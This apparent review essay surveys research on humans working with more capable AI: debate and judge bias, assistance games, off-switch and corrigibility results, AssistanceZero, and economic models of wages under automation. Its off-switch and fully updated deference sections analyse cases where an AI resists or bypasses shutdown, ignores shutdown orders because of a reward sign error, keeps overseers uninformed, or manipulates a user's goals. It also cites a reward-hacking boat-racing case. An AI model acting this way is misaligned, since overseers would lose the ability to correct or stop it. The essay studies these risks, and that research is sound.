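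### Questions that nobody can state formally

Most of what people want from an AI has no formal statement. Nobody can define in Lean what makes a treatment right for a particular patient, or what it means for an AI to behave well when nobody is watching. People can sometimes formalise part of a question, such as the minimum distance between aircraft, but a proof then covers only that part.

Debate is supposed to cover the rest, but Nayebi notes that the theory requires the judge to be correct and unbiased. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well ordinary people do with simpler kinds of help than debate. In their first study, 192 people discussed hard questions with a 2023 version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no difference to their overall accuracy, although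 it helped on the questions the model had got wrong. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that people who sent more than one message were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. The participants may have done well by answering what they knew and trusting the model on everything else. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

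A judge who hears from only one persuasive AI is at particular risk of being misled. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which language models argued for answers that could be right or wrong. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, which lowered the judges' accuracy. Debate might prevent this by giving the judge an equally persuasive opponent to hear. It can do so only if true arguments are easier to defend than false ones, which no theorem about computation can establish for human judges.

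### Knowing that an answer is right and understanding it

In the network protocol, the verifier becomes almost certain that two networks differ without learning any difference between them. Mathematicians were in a similar position after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to ENTER.CO, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that the proof was "exceedingly likely to be correct" but that no human understood it yet.

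De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to share and follow a proof and gain insight from it. By that standard, Claude's argument isn't a proof. That definition seems too strict, because mathematicians can now safely build on the Riemann hypothesis whether or not they call the code that established it a proof. But the lack of insight is still a loss. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Terence Tao calls the knowledge surrounding a proof its "penumbra". This includes which approaches failed and why, and which steps matter most. A mathematician without it can use the result but will struggle to tell whether the method would solve a related problem.

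Mathematicians may come to understand an AI proof later, once it has been shortened. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof at about 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's own guess that most of it is unnecessary. OpenAI's earlier results, from October, included a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, and within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had reduced the argument to half a page.

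## Models of an AI that assists a human whose goals it must learn

People can rarely state what they want from an assistant as exactly as a proof checker needs a theorem to be stated. Computer scientists, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, have therefore modelled an AI that starts out uncertain about a person's goal and learns it from what the person does. In these models the human contributes knowledge of the goal, so the two can do better together even if the AI is better at every task.

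### Why people cannot fully state their goals

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare instructing an AI with writing a contract. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. Economists have long recognised that people can rarely write one. They fail to foresee some situations, find others too costly to describe, and leave out terms that a court could not check. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

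AI designers have the same difficulties when they write a reward function, the rule that scores an AI's behaviour. OpenAI once rewarded an AI for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The AI scored highly by circling some targets that earned points, and never finished the race.

Suppose a company pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The worker walks around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, because law and custom supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. A general rule such as "change as little as possible" would be a poor substitute for law and custom, since the boxes might hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will require AI that can consult norms and institutions outside its own reward function,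 as the worker does.

Rewarding the measurable part of a job more strongly can worsen the overall result. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward test scores, because rewarding scores would draw effort away from the parts of teaching that tests cannot measure. Similarly, a strong reward for arriving quickly could make a self-driving car worse at making room for other drivers.

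### The assistance game

An assistance game leaves the goal out of the AI's instructions and makes learning it part of the task. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game with these parts:

- a set of possible states of the world, *s*
- the actions open to the human, *a*_H, and to the AI, *a*_R
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
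- a goal parameter *θ*, which stays fixed and which only the human observes
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; *θ*), which is the same for both players
- starting probabilities for the state and *θ*, which both players know
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight

The players' joint aim is to maximise the expected value of

Σ *γ*^*t* *R*(*s*_*t*, *a*_H,*t*, *a*_R,*t*; *θ*),

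where the sum runs over all time steps *t*. The AI receives the human's reward without taking over the human's desires. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it learns to bring that person coffee and does not start wanting coffee itself.

In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. The person goes first and makes two items. After seeing them, the robot can make 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a robot that learns nothing does best by making 50 of each, which are worth 50 in total. When the robot can learn from the person's choice, its output is worth about 68 on average. The person's own two items are worth only about 1.5, so nearly all of the person's contribution is information.

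In this model, the human's information becomes more valuable as the AI becomes more capable, which reverses the usual effect. In theories of joint judgement, for example, a more accurate AI leaves the human fewer errors to correct. Here, a robot that could make 1,000 times as many items would make the person's information about 1,000 times as valuable. But this requires the human to be the only convenient source of that information, and a very capable AI might find others.

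Finding the best strategies for both players is hard because the AI has to plan for everything it might learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified the problem by proving that the AI needs to remember only the current state and its current beliefs about *θ*. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) then cut the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume a perfectly rational human.

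### Acting as a teacher and reading actions as teaching

Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one item of each kind, worth 1. But the robot would take two staples as a sign of a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the person's own output by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

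Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen goals. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to inform it than from ones that earned the most reward. For example, a demonstrator trying to teach the robot visited two valuable places on the map, while one trying to earn the most reward went straight to the better place and stayed there.

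The AI can gain by expecting such teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot building one of two shapes. They have already stacked two blocks. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot gives A only a 20% chance. The person places a block at the side, and the robot moves next.

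A robot that reads this literally assumes the person is choosing as if alone. Someone building A would always place the block at the side, and someone building B would do so half the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing the block at the side raises the probability of A only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one-third, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. Placing the first block on top would have made the robot certain of B, so the person has no way to get shape A.

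A robot reasons differently if it expects the person to teach it. It assumes that someone who wanted B would have placed the block on top, because that move leaves no doubt about the goal. Since the person placed the block on the side, the robot concludes that the goal must be A. Signaling the goal this way requires no extra work, because a person building B needs both blocks anyway and can place either one first.

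Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible result whenever each goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by signalling. For each goal to have its own signal, there can be no more goals than actions the human can choose from at that step, so most real goals would need a longer exchange.

The robot can also be badly wrong if the person isn't trying to teach. In the example, two-thirds of the people who placed a block at the side without thinking about the robot would want B, yet the robot would be certain they wanted A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue in the design's defense that it at least gives the person a way to get either shape.

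### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the goal would make an AI let people turn it off. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, since it usually cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In their game, an AI considering an action can take it at once and bypass the switch, turn itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and let the human allow it or press the switch.

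Suppose the AI thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A human who knew the true value and never erred would allow only the good action, so deferring would be worth 6. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10*e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 if *e* is below 0.4. The same calculation gives stricter limits as the AI becomes surer that the action is good:

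| AI's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring pays if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 1% |

When the stakes are equal, the AI does better by deferring if the human would be wrong less often than the AI's own best guess. The incentive to defer therefore shrinks as the AI learns. Even with a human who is never wrong, the gain from deferring falls from 4 points in the top row to 0.1 in the bottom row.

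Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a more general formula. Suppose the AI's beliefs about the action's value *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and the human allows the action with probability *π*(*U*). Deferring then beats the AI's next best option by

*σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| P(human overrules the AI's best guess).

The slope *π*′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value. If the decision were random, like a power cut caused by lightning, the slope would be zero and deferring could never be better than not deferring. A more certain AI has a smaller *σ*², so it benefits less from deferring to the same human.

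Sometimes an AI should not defer to a human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not have an off switch within the toddler's reach, because the car has a roughly correct estimate of what it should do and the toddler cannot judge its driving. Designers could make an AI defer more by keeping it artificially uncertain about the human's goal, but it would then be less useful. The loss grows with the number of actions the AI could propose, because an AI with little information about the goal will often propose the wrong action.

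The basic game also assumes that the human knows the action's value. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the AI different information. Even an AI that shares the goal of a perfectly rational human then sometimes does best to avoid shutdown, because it has facts that the human lacks. More communication never lowers the best result the pair can expect, but it can lead the AI to defer less often.

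### Fully updated deference

An AI might be able to learn the goal without letting a human switch it off. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being good, and is worth 10 if good, −10 if bad and 0 if the AI is switched off first. Deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time is then worth 5. If the AI could instead disable the switch, study the person's old messages and judge the action with a 1% chance of error, that would be worth 5.9, minus any loss from the delay. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their game, in which the AI can learn about the goal only from whether the human presses the switch.

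The article *updated deference*, on the forum LessWrong, develops this into an objection to using uncertainty about goals as a safety measure. An AI that defers because people know more about the goal would do even better, by its own standards, if it learned what they know and then pursued the goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

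If designers made the AI believe it could not learn the goal by watching people, it also could not learn anything from their pressing the switch, and would have no reason to let them press it. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve does not help, because the AI would act on the average of the remaining possible goals, as if it had a fixed goal.

If the AI is learning the right goal, bypassing the off switch may be good for the human too, but it is dangerous if the AI's design is flawed. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but doesn't know the colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks them for the colour and then carries on.

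The blog also published an exchange between Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped to develop assistance games, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that the example depends on the AI starting out with zero probability on anything people really want. An AI with broader beliefs would act cautiously and ask permission while it was still learning. People might also object to the AI continuing to observe them, so it would have reason to ask about that too unless observing was certain to be harmless. Russell added that people would probably be much better off with the AI's help than without it if its idea of the goal were slightly wrong but still gave them 99.9% of what they could have had.

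Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating once gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which may happen long before it is certain. He also expects that an AI using any rule people currently know how to write for learning human values would settle on something far from those values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to switch off, but it would not make a faulty AI accept correction.

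According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that no evidence would correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an ordinary programming error could have this effect. In one of the paper's games, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The AI's reward function also has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes the −50 look like +54. An AI with this error is still unsure whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but either looks better than shutdown, so it ignores an order to shut down.

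The disaster happens 5% of the time and lowers the average score by 2.5 points, more than the human can gain from all the other cases. Programming the AI to obey every shutdown order lets the human average 0.9 points by recommending the safe action and ordering a shutdown if the AI starts on the risky one anyway. This fix fails if the AI can avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works.

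Russell's reply is sound for an AI whose starting beliefs include the true goal. The 99.9% figure depends on the assumption that the AI's error does people little harm, but Carey's example shows that one wrong sign can do great harm. Uncertainty about the goal gives the least protection when designers have made a mistake of this kind, which is also when a safety switch matters most. For this reason, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead modifies a goal so that the AI accepts changes to it. Unlike the off-switch result, this method does not require the AI to be pursuing the human's goal already.

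### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very small settings, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger assistance game in an environment based on Minecraft. A person builds a house from blocks, and an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions, though usually only a few actions are available at any moment. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each wrong block.

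A standard reinforcement learning method called PPO could easily build a known house but failed when it had to infer the plan. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, uses these predictions to choose what to do.

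Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the methods with a simulated human, who completed 71% of the house alone in 200 building actions. The best version of PPO built 7% of the house. AssistanceZero built 27%, which reduced the human's actions to 158 and raised the share of the house completed to 80%.

Training an assistant this way requires a realistic simulated human. After three minutes, real people had completed 25% of a house. Simulated humans trained only to earn reward had completed about 80%, and those that only imitated recorded human actions had completed about 9%. Simulated humans that combined imitation with planning had completed 26%, so the researchers used them to train the final assistant.

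They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One predicted what the human would do next, as an autocomplete tool does for programmers. The other was trained further to copy an expert human assistant, as developers do when they fine-tune a chatbot on good answers. With the improved simulated human, the imitators built 2% and 3% of the house, and AssistanceZero built 26%. The simulated human needed 245 actions alone, about 240 with either imitator and 179 with AssistanceZero.

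In the test with real people, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero impressed participants by learning from corrections. If they broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others that were wrong in the same way.

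The results are good evidence that an AI can learn a complicated goal from a person's actions. They are weaker evidence about cases with a large capability gap, since the human expert was still the more helpful assistant. The goal was also unusually clear, because participants saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint and a program could score every block.

Laidlaw and colleagues hope to use assistance games to train chatbots. Developers now often train chatbots on human approval, which can reward an AI for fooling people. In the proposed version, a simulated user would have a written task hidden from the chatbot, and another language model would judge whether the conversation had accomplished it. The Minecraft study did not compare assistance games with full training on human approval.

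### What an assistant can provably learn

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee of how close its learning algorithms get to the best possible result in a game with many rounds. AssistanceZero has no such guarantee. In each round of the game, the human sees the current goal and acts, and the assistant sees only the action before responding. They start with no shared language, so they must learn what each action should mean.

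The difficulty is the number of possible conventions, each of which assigns an action to every goal and a response to every action. With ten goals, ten human actions and ten responses, there are 10^20 conventions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues provide efficient algorithms whose average reward, over enough rounds, approaches at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of what the best convention would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which computer scientists generally believe is false.

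The 63% is a worst-case figure, and many games will be easier. But in the hardest cases the limit applies no matter how intelligent the assistant is, because it comes from the amount of computation required.

The guarantee also requires the human to follow a demanding algorithm that keeps calculating good conventions for both players. In the model, the assistant learns the reward after every round. That may be realistic for an AI that recommends films, but one that helps someone choose a career might wait years to find out how well it did.

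### The assumptions when the AI is far more capable

The original assistance game assumes that the human has one fixed goal. Astral Codex Ten points out that people's wishes change, conflict and sometimes depend on how the options are worded. Someone who spends a day writing and deleting drafts does not have that as their goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that no single precise measure of value can represent human preferences, partly because people cannot compare some options. Assuming a fixed goal becomes a serious problem if an AI takes on projects that last for decades, because the person has far more time to change their mind than when the AI finishes a task in minutes.

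The AI also needs an accurate model of human error. Suppose it is 95% sure that an action is good, and the human would judge wrongly 2% of the time. Deferring is worth 9.3 and acting alone is worth 9, so the AI should defer. If it overestimates the error rate at 8%, it will act alone. A better AI may model people more accurately, but it also needs more accuracy, because when it is 99% sure, it should defer only if the human's error rate is below 1%.

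Similarly, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot obeys less than it should when its model lacks some features of the human's goal. For example, a robot drilling at midnight that has no concept of noise might treat an order to stop as a mistake. Extra, irrelevant features make a robot more obedient, so designers can reduce the risk by including more features in the model than they think it needs.

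If the AI has far more information, the human may still have the right to stop it but not know when to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this using the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (the ability to get one's choice carried out). The air traffic controller who receives a new route every 1.8 seconds has only formal authority. Aghion and Tirole also showed that an agent may put less effort into gathering information if a well-informed principal is likely to overrule it. An AI with aims of its own could therefore have a reason to keep its overseers uninformed.

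A shared reward is much harder to build into a real system than to write into a mathematical model. AssistanceZero shows that a neural network can learn to assist when a program calculates the shared reward exactly. Even in that setting, a small change to the reward could create a bad incentive. In one attempt to improve PPO, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed, and they warned that it might gain by preventing the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself. If the human and the AI have different objectives, the theory needs a different kind of game.

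The models also assume that the goal *θ* is fixed, so the AI gains nothing by manipulating what the person wants. Real goals can change in conversation, especially with an AI that predicts people well. Suppose someone wants to learn the piano and has a 30% chance of succeeding with the AI's help. The AI could instead persuade them to want only recordings, which it can supply every time. If designers reward the AI for satisfying whatever goal the person ends up with, it gets more reward by persuading them. If they reward it only for satisfying the original goal, it will keep pressing piano lessons on someone who has given them up for good reasons.

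Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow goals to change from round to round, but their guarantee holds only if the changes do not depend on earlier rounds. They prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when the changes do depend on earlier rounds. To build an assistant for the would-be pianist, designers would first have to decide which changes of mind the assistant should respect.

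## Economic models of humans working alongside AI

In an assistance game, a person is useful to a far more capable AI because the person knows the goal. Economists instead study the person's labour. They use models to work out whether people would still have useful work if AI were better at every task, and how much that work would pay.

### Comparative advantage

Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The economist David Ricardo made this argument about countries in 1817. It rests on comparative advantage, which is the ability to produce something while giving up less of other things than a partner would.

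Suppose that in an hour a person can make 1 unit of product A or 1 of product B, while an AI can make 1,000 As or 100 Bs. To make one B, the person gives up 1 A, while the AI gives up 10. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in B, although the AI makes Bs 100 times as fast.

If the person spends an hour making a B, the AI saves the 36 seconds it would have needed and can use them to make 10 As. If the person spends that hour making an A instead, the AI saves only 3.6 seconds. If the AI's owner gives the person more than 1 A but fewer than 10 As for the B, both are better off.

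The economics writer Noah Smith applies this argument to AI. In passages quoted in the blog post *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Smith accepts that AI may surpass people at every conceivable task, but thinks the vast majority of people could still have well-paid jobs. He argues that something, such as the supply of chips, will always limit the number of AIs, so their owners will keep them on the most valuable work. If an AI could be doing fusion research, using it to draw portraits would mean giving up that much more valuable work, so a person might get the job instead.

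### Transaction costs

The AI gains from the trade only if dealing with the person takes it less than 36 seconds. If briefing the person and checking the B take 20 seconds, the AI saves 16 seconds, enough to make about 4 As. If they take 40 seconds, the AI would do better to make the B itself. Economists use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and checking the result.

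A faster AI does not necessarily make this problem worse. An AI ten times as fast at everything would save only 3.6 seconds, but it might also write the briefing in a tenth of the time. The trade fails when some of what the AI loses by trading does not shrink as the AI improves. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* gives the example of valuable inputs, which people may use less well than AI. If each B needs a part worth 50 As and the person ruins one part in four, the average loss is 12.5 As, more than the trade's potential gain of 10 As.

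Handing work back and forth also takes time within a single job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that this lost time can outweigh the gains from comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can fetch data, analyse it and draft a report. A person takes ten minutes to check any piece of AI work, and the AI starts again if the work is wrong. The AI succeeds 95% of the time at fetching and at drafting, but only 80% of the time at analysis. Considered alone, the analysis should go to the person, because doing it takes them 12 minutes and checking the AI's attempts would take 12.5 minutes on average.

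If the person does the analysis, however, they must also check the data before it and the report after it, for a total of about 33 minutes. If the AI does all three steps and the person checks only the report, the average is about 14 minutes, including failed attempts. The 14-minute estimate assumes that the report is no harder to check when the AI has also done the earlier steps. That seems doubtful if a mistake in the data leaves no trace in the report. Still, in data on how people use AI, Demirer and colleagues found that, as expected, a step was more likely to go to AI when the steps next to it did.

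Transaction costs can also protect human work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models a firm that uses AI for a task when compute (computing power) and human review together cost less than having a person do the task. If the task takes a person an hour at $40 and reviewing the AI's version takes 15 minutes, the firm will switch to AI once the compute costs less than $30. If review takes longer than the task, the firm will not switch even if compute is free. When the firm switches, the human labour in each task falls to the time needed for review.

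### The cost of another copy

Smith's argument depends on the AI's time staying scarce, but an owner who needs more of it can run another copy. If a copy costs $20 an hour to run and makes 100 Bs in that time, each B costs 20 cents. Nobody will then pay more than 20 cents an hour to a person who takes an hour to make one B.

| Cost of running a copy for an hour | Most that a person can earn in an hour making Bs |
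|---|---|
| $2,000 | $20 |
| $20 | 20 cents |
| 20 cents | 0.2 cents |

The person has a comparative advantage in B in every row. Comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but does not guarantee that the task will pay a living wage.

A wage of 20 cents need not mean poverty, because it still buys 1 B or 10 As, and without the AI the person could make only one of either. The danger comes from goods that AI labour alone cannot make cheap, such as food, which needs land and energy that data centres also use. Smith concedes that AI owners could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford to eat, but expects governments to prevent this. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out in reply that this is a prediction about politics, not an economic argument for continued employment. Both sides also assume that the stronger party will pay for what it wants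 instead of taking it.

In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a worker with exactly the AI's abilities is worth the cost of one machine, but someone who coordinates better than the AI can be worth more, even if the AI far exceeds them in every field. In one simulation, the AI's competence rose from 4 to 12 on the model's scale. Workers with a competence of 6 and no advantage in coordination were no longer employed. Coordinators with a competence of only 1 moved into teams of AIs and kept their jobs, although their wages fell. The simulation held the AI's coordination ability fixed, so it does not show what would happen to coordinators if that ability improved.

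### Complements and substitutes

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs that firms use when their relative price changes by 1%. With human input *H* and AI input *M*, a standard formula for output is

*Y* = (½*H*^*ρ* + ½*M*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*).

If *σ* is near 0, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. If *σ* is 1, the formula becomes multiplicative, *Y* = √(*HM*). If *σ* is infinite, the inputs add up. Economists usually call the inputs complements when *σ* is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

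The table shows what happens when AI input grows from 1 to 100 while human input stays at 1. In every row, output starts at 1, the wage at 0.5 and labour's share of income at 50%. The calculation assumes that competition makes the wage equal to what an extra unit of labour adds to output.

| Elasticity *σ* | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
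| 2 | 30 | 2.8 | 9% |
| Infinite | 51 | 0.5 | 1% |

In the first three rows, more AI raises wages, even where people and AI are substitutes. It does not raise them only when the two are perfect substitutes. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) similarly finds that AI's effect on wages changes direction only when labour and AI are perfect substitutes, a case outside the range of existing estimates.

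Those estimates may be a poor guide to AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, notes that the literature mostly measures substitution between labour and traditional capital. It found no direct estimates for AI in Latin America, so it tried values from 0.8 to 1.6. More AI would raise labour's share at one end of that range and lower it at the other.

Tasks can be complements even when people and machines are substitutes. A restaurant needs both cooking and washing-up, but this protects the wage of the person washing up only until a machine can do that job. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which complementary tasks slow growth because human labour improves slowly and holds back the rest. But *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) proves that even when tasks are complements, automation can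 keep spreading until capital does all the production.

### Restrepo's model of an economy run on compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where this process ends if AI can eventually do everything. The amount of any kind of work *ω* that the economy completes is

*X*(*ω*) = *L*(*ω*) + *Q*(*ω*)/*α*(*ω*).

Here *L* is human labour, *Q* is compute, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge that makes *α* finite for every kind of work. This includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machines, and interpersonal work such as therapy, where Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch. Restrepo also assumes that total compute grows without limit and that doubling every kind of work doubles output.

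#### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Work is a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing with a fixed amount of that work unless the work's value rises without limit. Restrepo's possible examples include producing energy, advancing science and maintaining infrastructure. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays bounded. Hospitality, literature and academic economics might be supplementary.

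Compute eventually does part or all of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people produced energy while AI did everything else, the supply of energy would stay fixed as the rest of the economy grew, so energy would become more and more valuable. Because *α* is finite, the value of energy would eventually exceed the cost of producing it with compute, and firms would start to do so. Firms never face the same growing incentive to automate supplementary work, so people may keep doing some of it.

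This seems to contradict Ricardo, since people and AI would do the same work. Restrepo replies that comparative advantage does not require both parties to specialise. When one country is far larger than the other, the larger country makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price. In the earlier example, an economy with millions of AIs would need far more Bs than people could make, so AIs would make Bs as well as As. One B would then sell for exactly 10 As, and an hour of the person's work would be worth 36 seconds of the AI's.

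#### From multiplying to adding

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and its output requires two tasks, with *Y* = √(*X*₁*X*₂). One unit of compute can replace one worker at any task AI can do. The table compares an economy in which AI can do only the first task with one in which it can do both.

| Compute | One task: output | One task: wage | Both tasks: output | Both tasks: wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
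| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 5,050 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 500,050 | 0.5 |

When only people can do the second task, output is √(compute × workers). Each added unit of compute makes workers more valuable, and labour always receives half of all income. When AI can do both tasks, output is ½(compute + workers). Compute and workers are now added instead of multiplied, even though the two tasks are as complementary as before. With 10,000 units of compute, labour's share is 1%.

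If all 100 workers in this second economy stopped working, output would fall from 5,050 to 5,000, whereas in the first economy it would fall to zero. People and AI together still produce more than AI alone, so they are complementary in the sense that the combination outperforms the better partner. But neither makes the other more productive any longer, which is the kind of complementarity economists usually care about.

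#### Wages as the compute that a worker saves

A worker in this economy earns the value of the compute they save, so the best work for them is whatever would take the most compute to replace. For example, if an accountant can either keep books, which would take 1 unit of compute to replace, or negotiate with tax inspectors, which would take 50, the accountant does better to negotiate and earns the value of 50 units. People who do supplementary work that AI has not taken over earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them, because otherwise firms would use compute instead.

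Wages stay positive because compute is scarce, and a computer that replaces a worker cannot do other work at the same time. Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy with no AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as before and earn more. That argument fails if the zone needs land or other scarce inputs that the AI economy also uses.

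Labour's share of income still tends to zero, because it cannot exceed

human compute / (human compute + total computer compute).

Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second, so 8 billion people together perform between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^27. Computers might one day reach 10^54 operations per second, which would make labour's share at most 8 × 10^−27, or effectively zero.

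The same formula can be used to estimate how far away that is. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second, so people would have more than 99.9% of the total. For their share to fall to 1%, compute would have to grow between 800,000-fold and 800-million-fold. Restrepo's figures imply that compute has grown about a thousandfold in the 18 years since 2007. At that average pace, the required growth would take about 35 to 55 years. These estimates are rough because an AI may need far more or far less compute than a brain to do the same job.

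The transition could also be hard for workers. If compute limits automation, wages change gradually as firms acquire enough compute to automate each task. If the limit is what AI can do, wages can fall suddenly. In the table's middle row, the wage falls from 5 to 0.5 as soon as AI can do the second task, even though output rises fivefold.

### Objections to Restrepo's assumptions

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question whether compute can replace all work. They argue that people watch athletes partly because the struggle is human, so no amount of compute would produce the same thing. But they add that this may not matter much for growth, since AI would only have to do enough kinds of work for output to keep growing. The rest of the model they discuss can still hold if sport is supplementary, meaning that growth doesn't depend on it.

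They also doubt that doubling labour and compute would always double output, because some materials, such as rare earth minerals, may stay scarce however much work AI does. Restrepo's formula for output has to represent what people want, which changes as they grow richer and spend more of their income on services such as healthcare and education. Some people may want work for its own sake, as a way to be creative or keep learning, and automation could take that from them.

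Thompson and colleagues' most serious objection for workers concerns wages. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but the economy is already partly automated. In the two-task example, wages under full automation are no lower than before AI, but they are a tenth of what workers earned just before full automation. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. They also warn that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop workers from being paid what they add to output.

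Finally, the model takes the growth of compute as given. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although the graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer. Better algorithms can partly make up for slower hardware progress. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Slow growth in compute would mainly delay Restrepo's result, and would prevent it only if compute stopped growing before there was enough of it to take over the remaining bottlenecks.

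### Human verification as the lasting bottleneck

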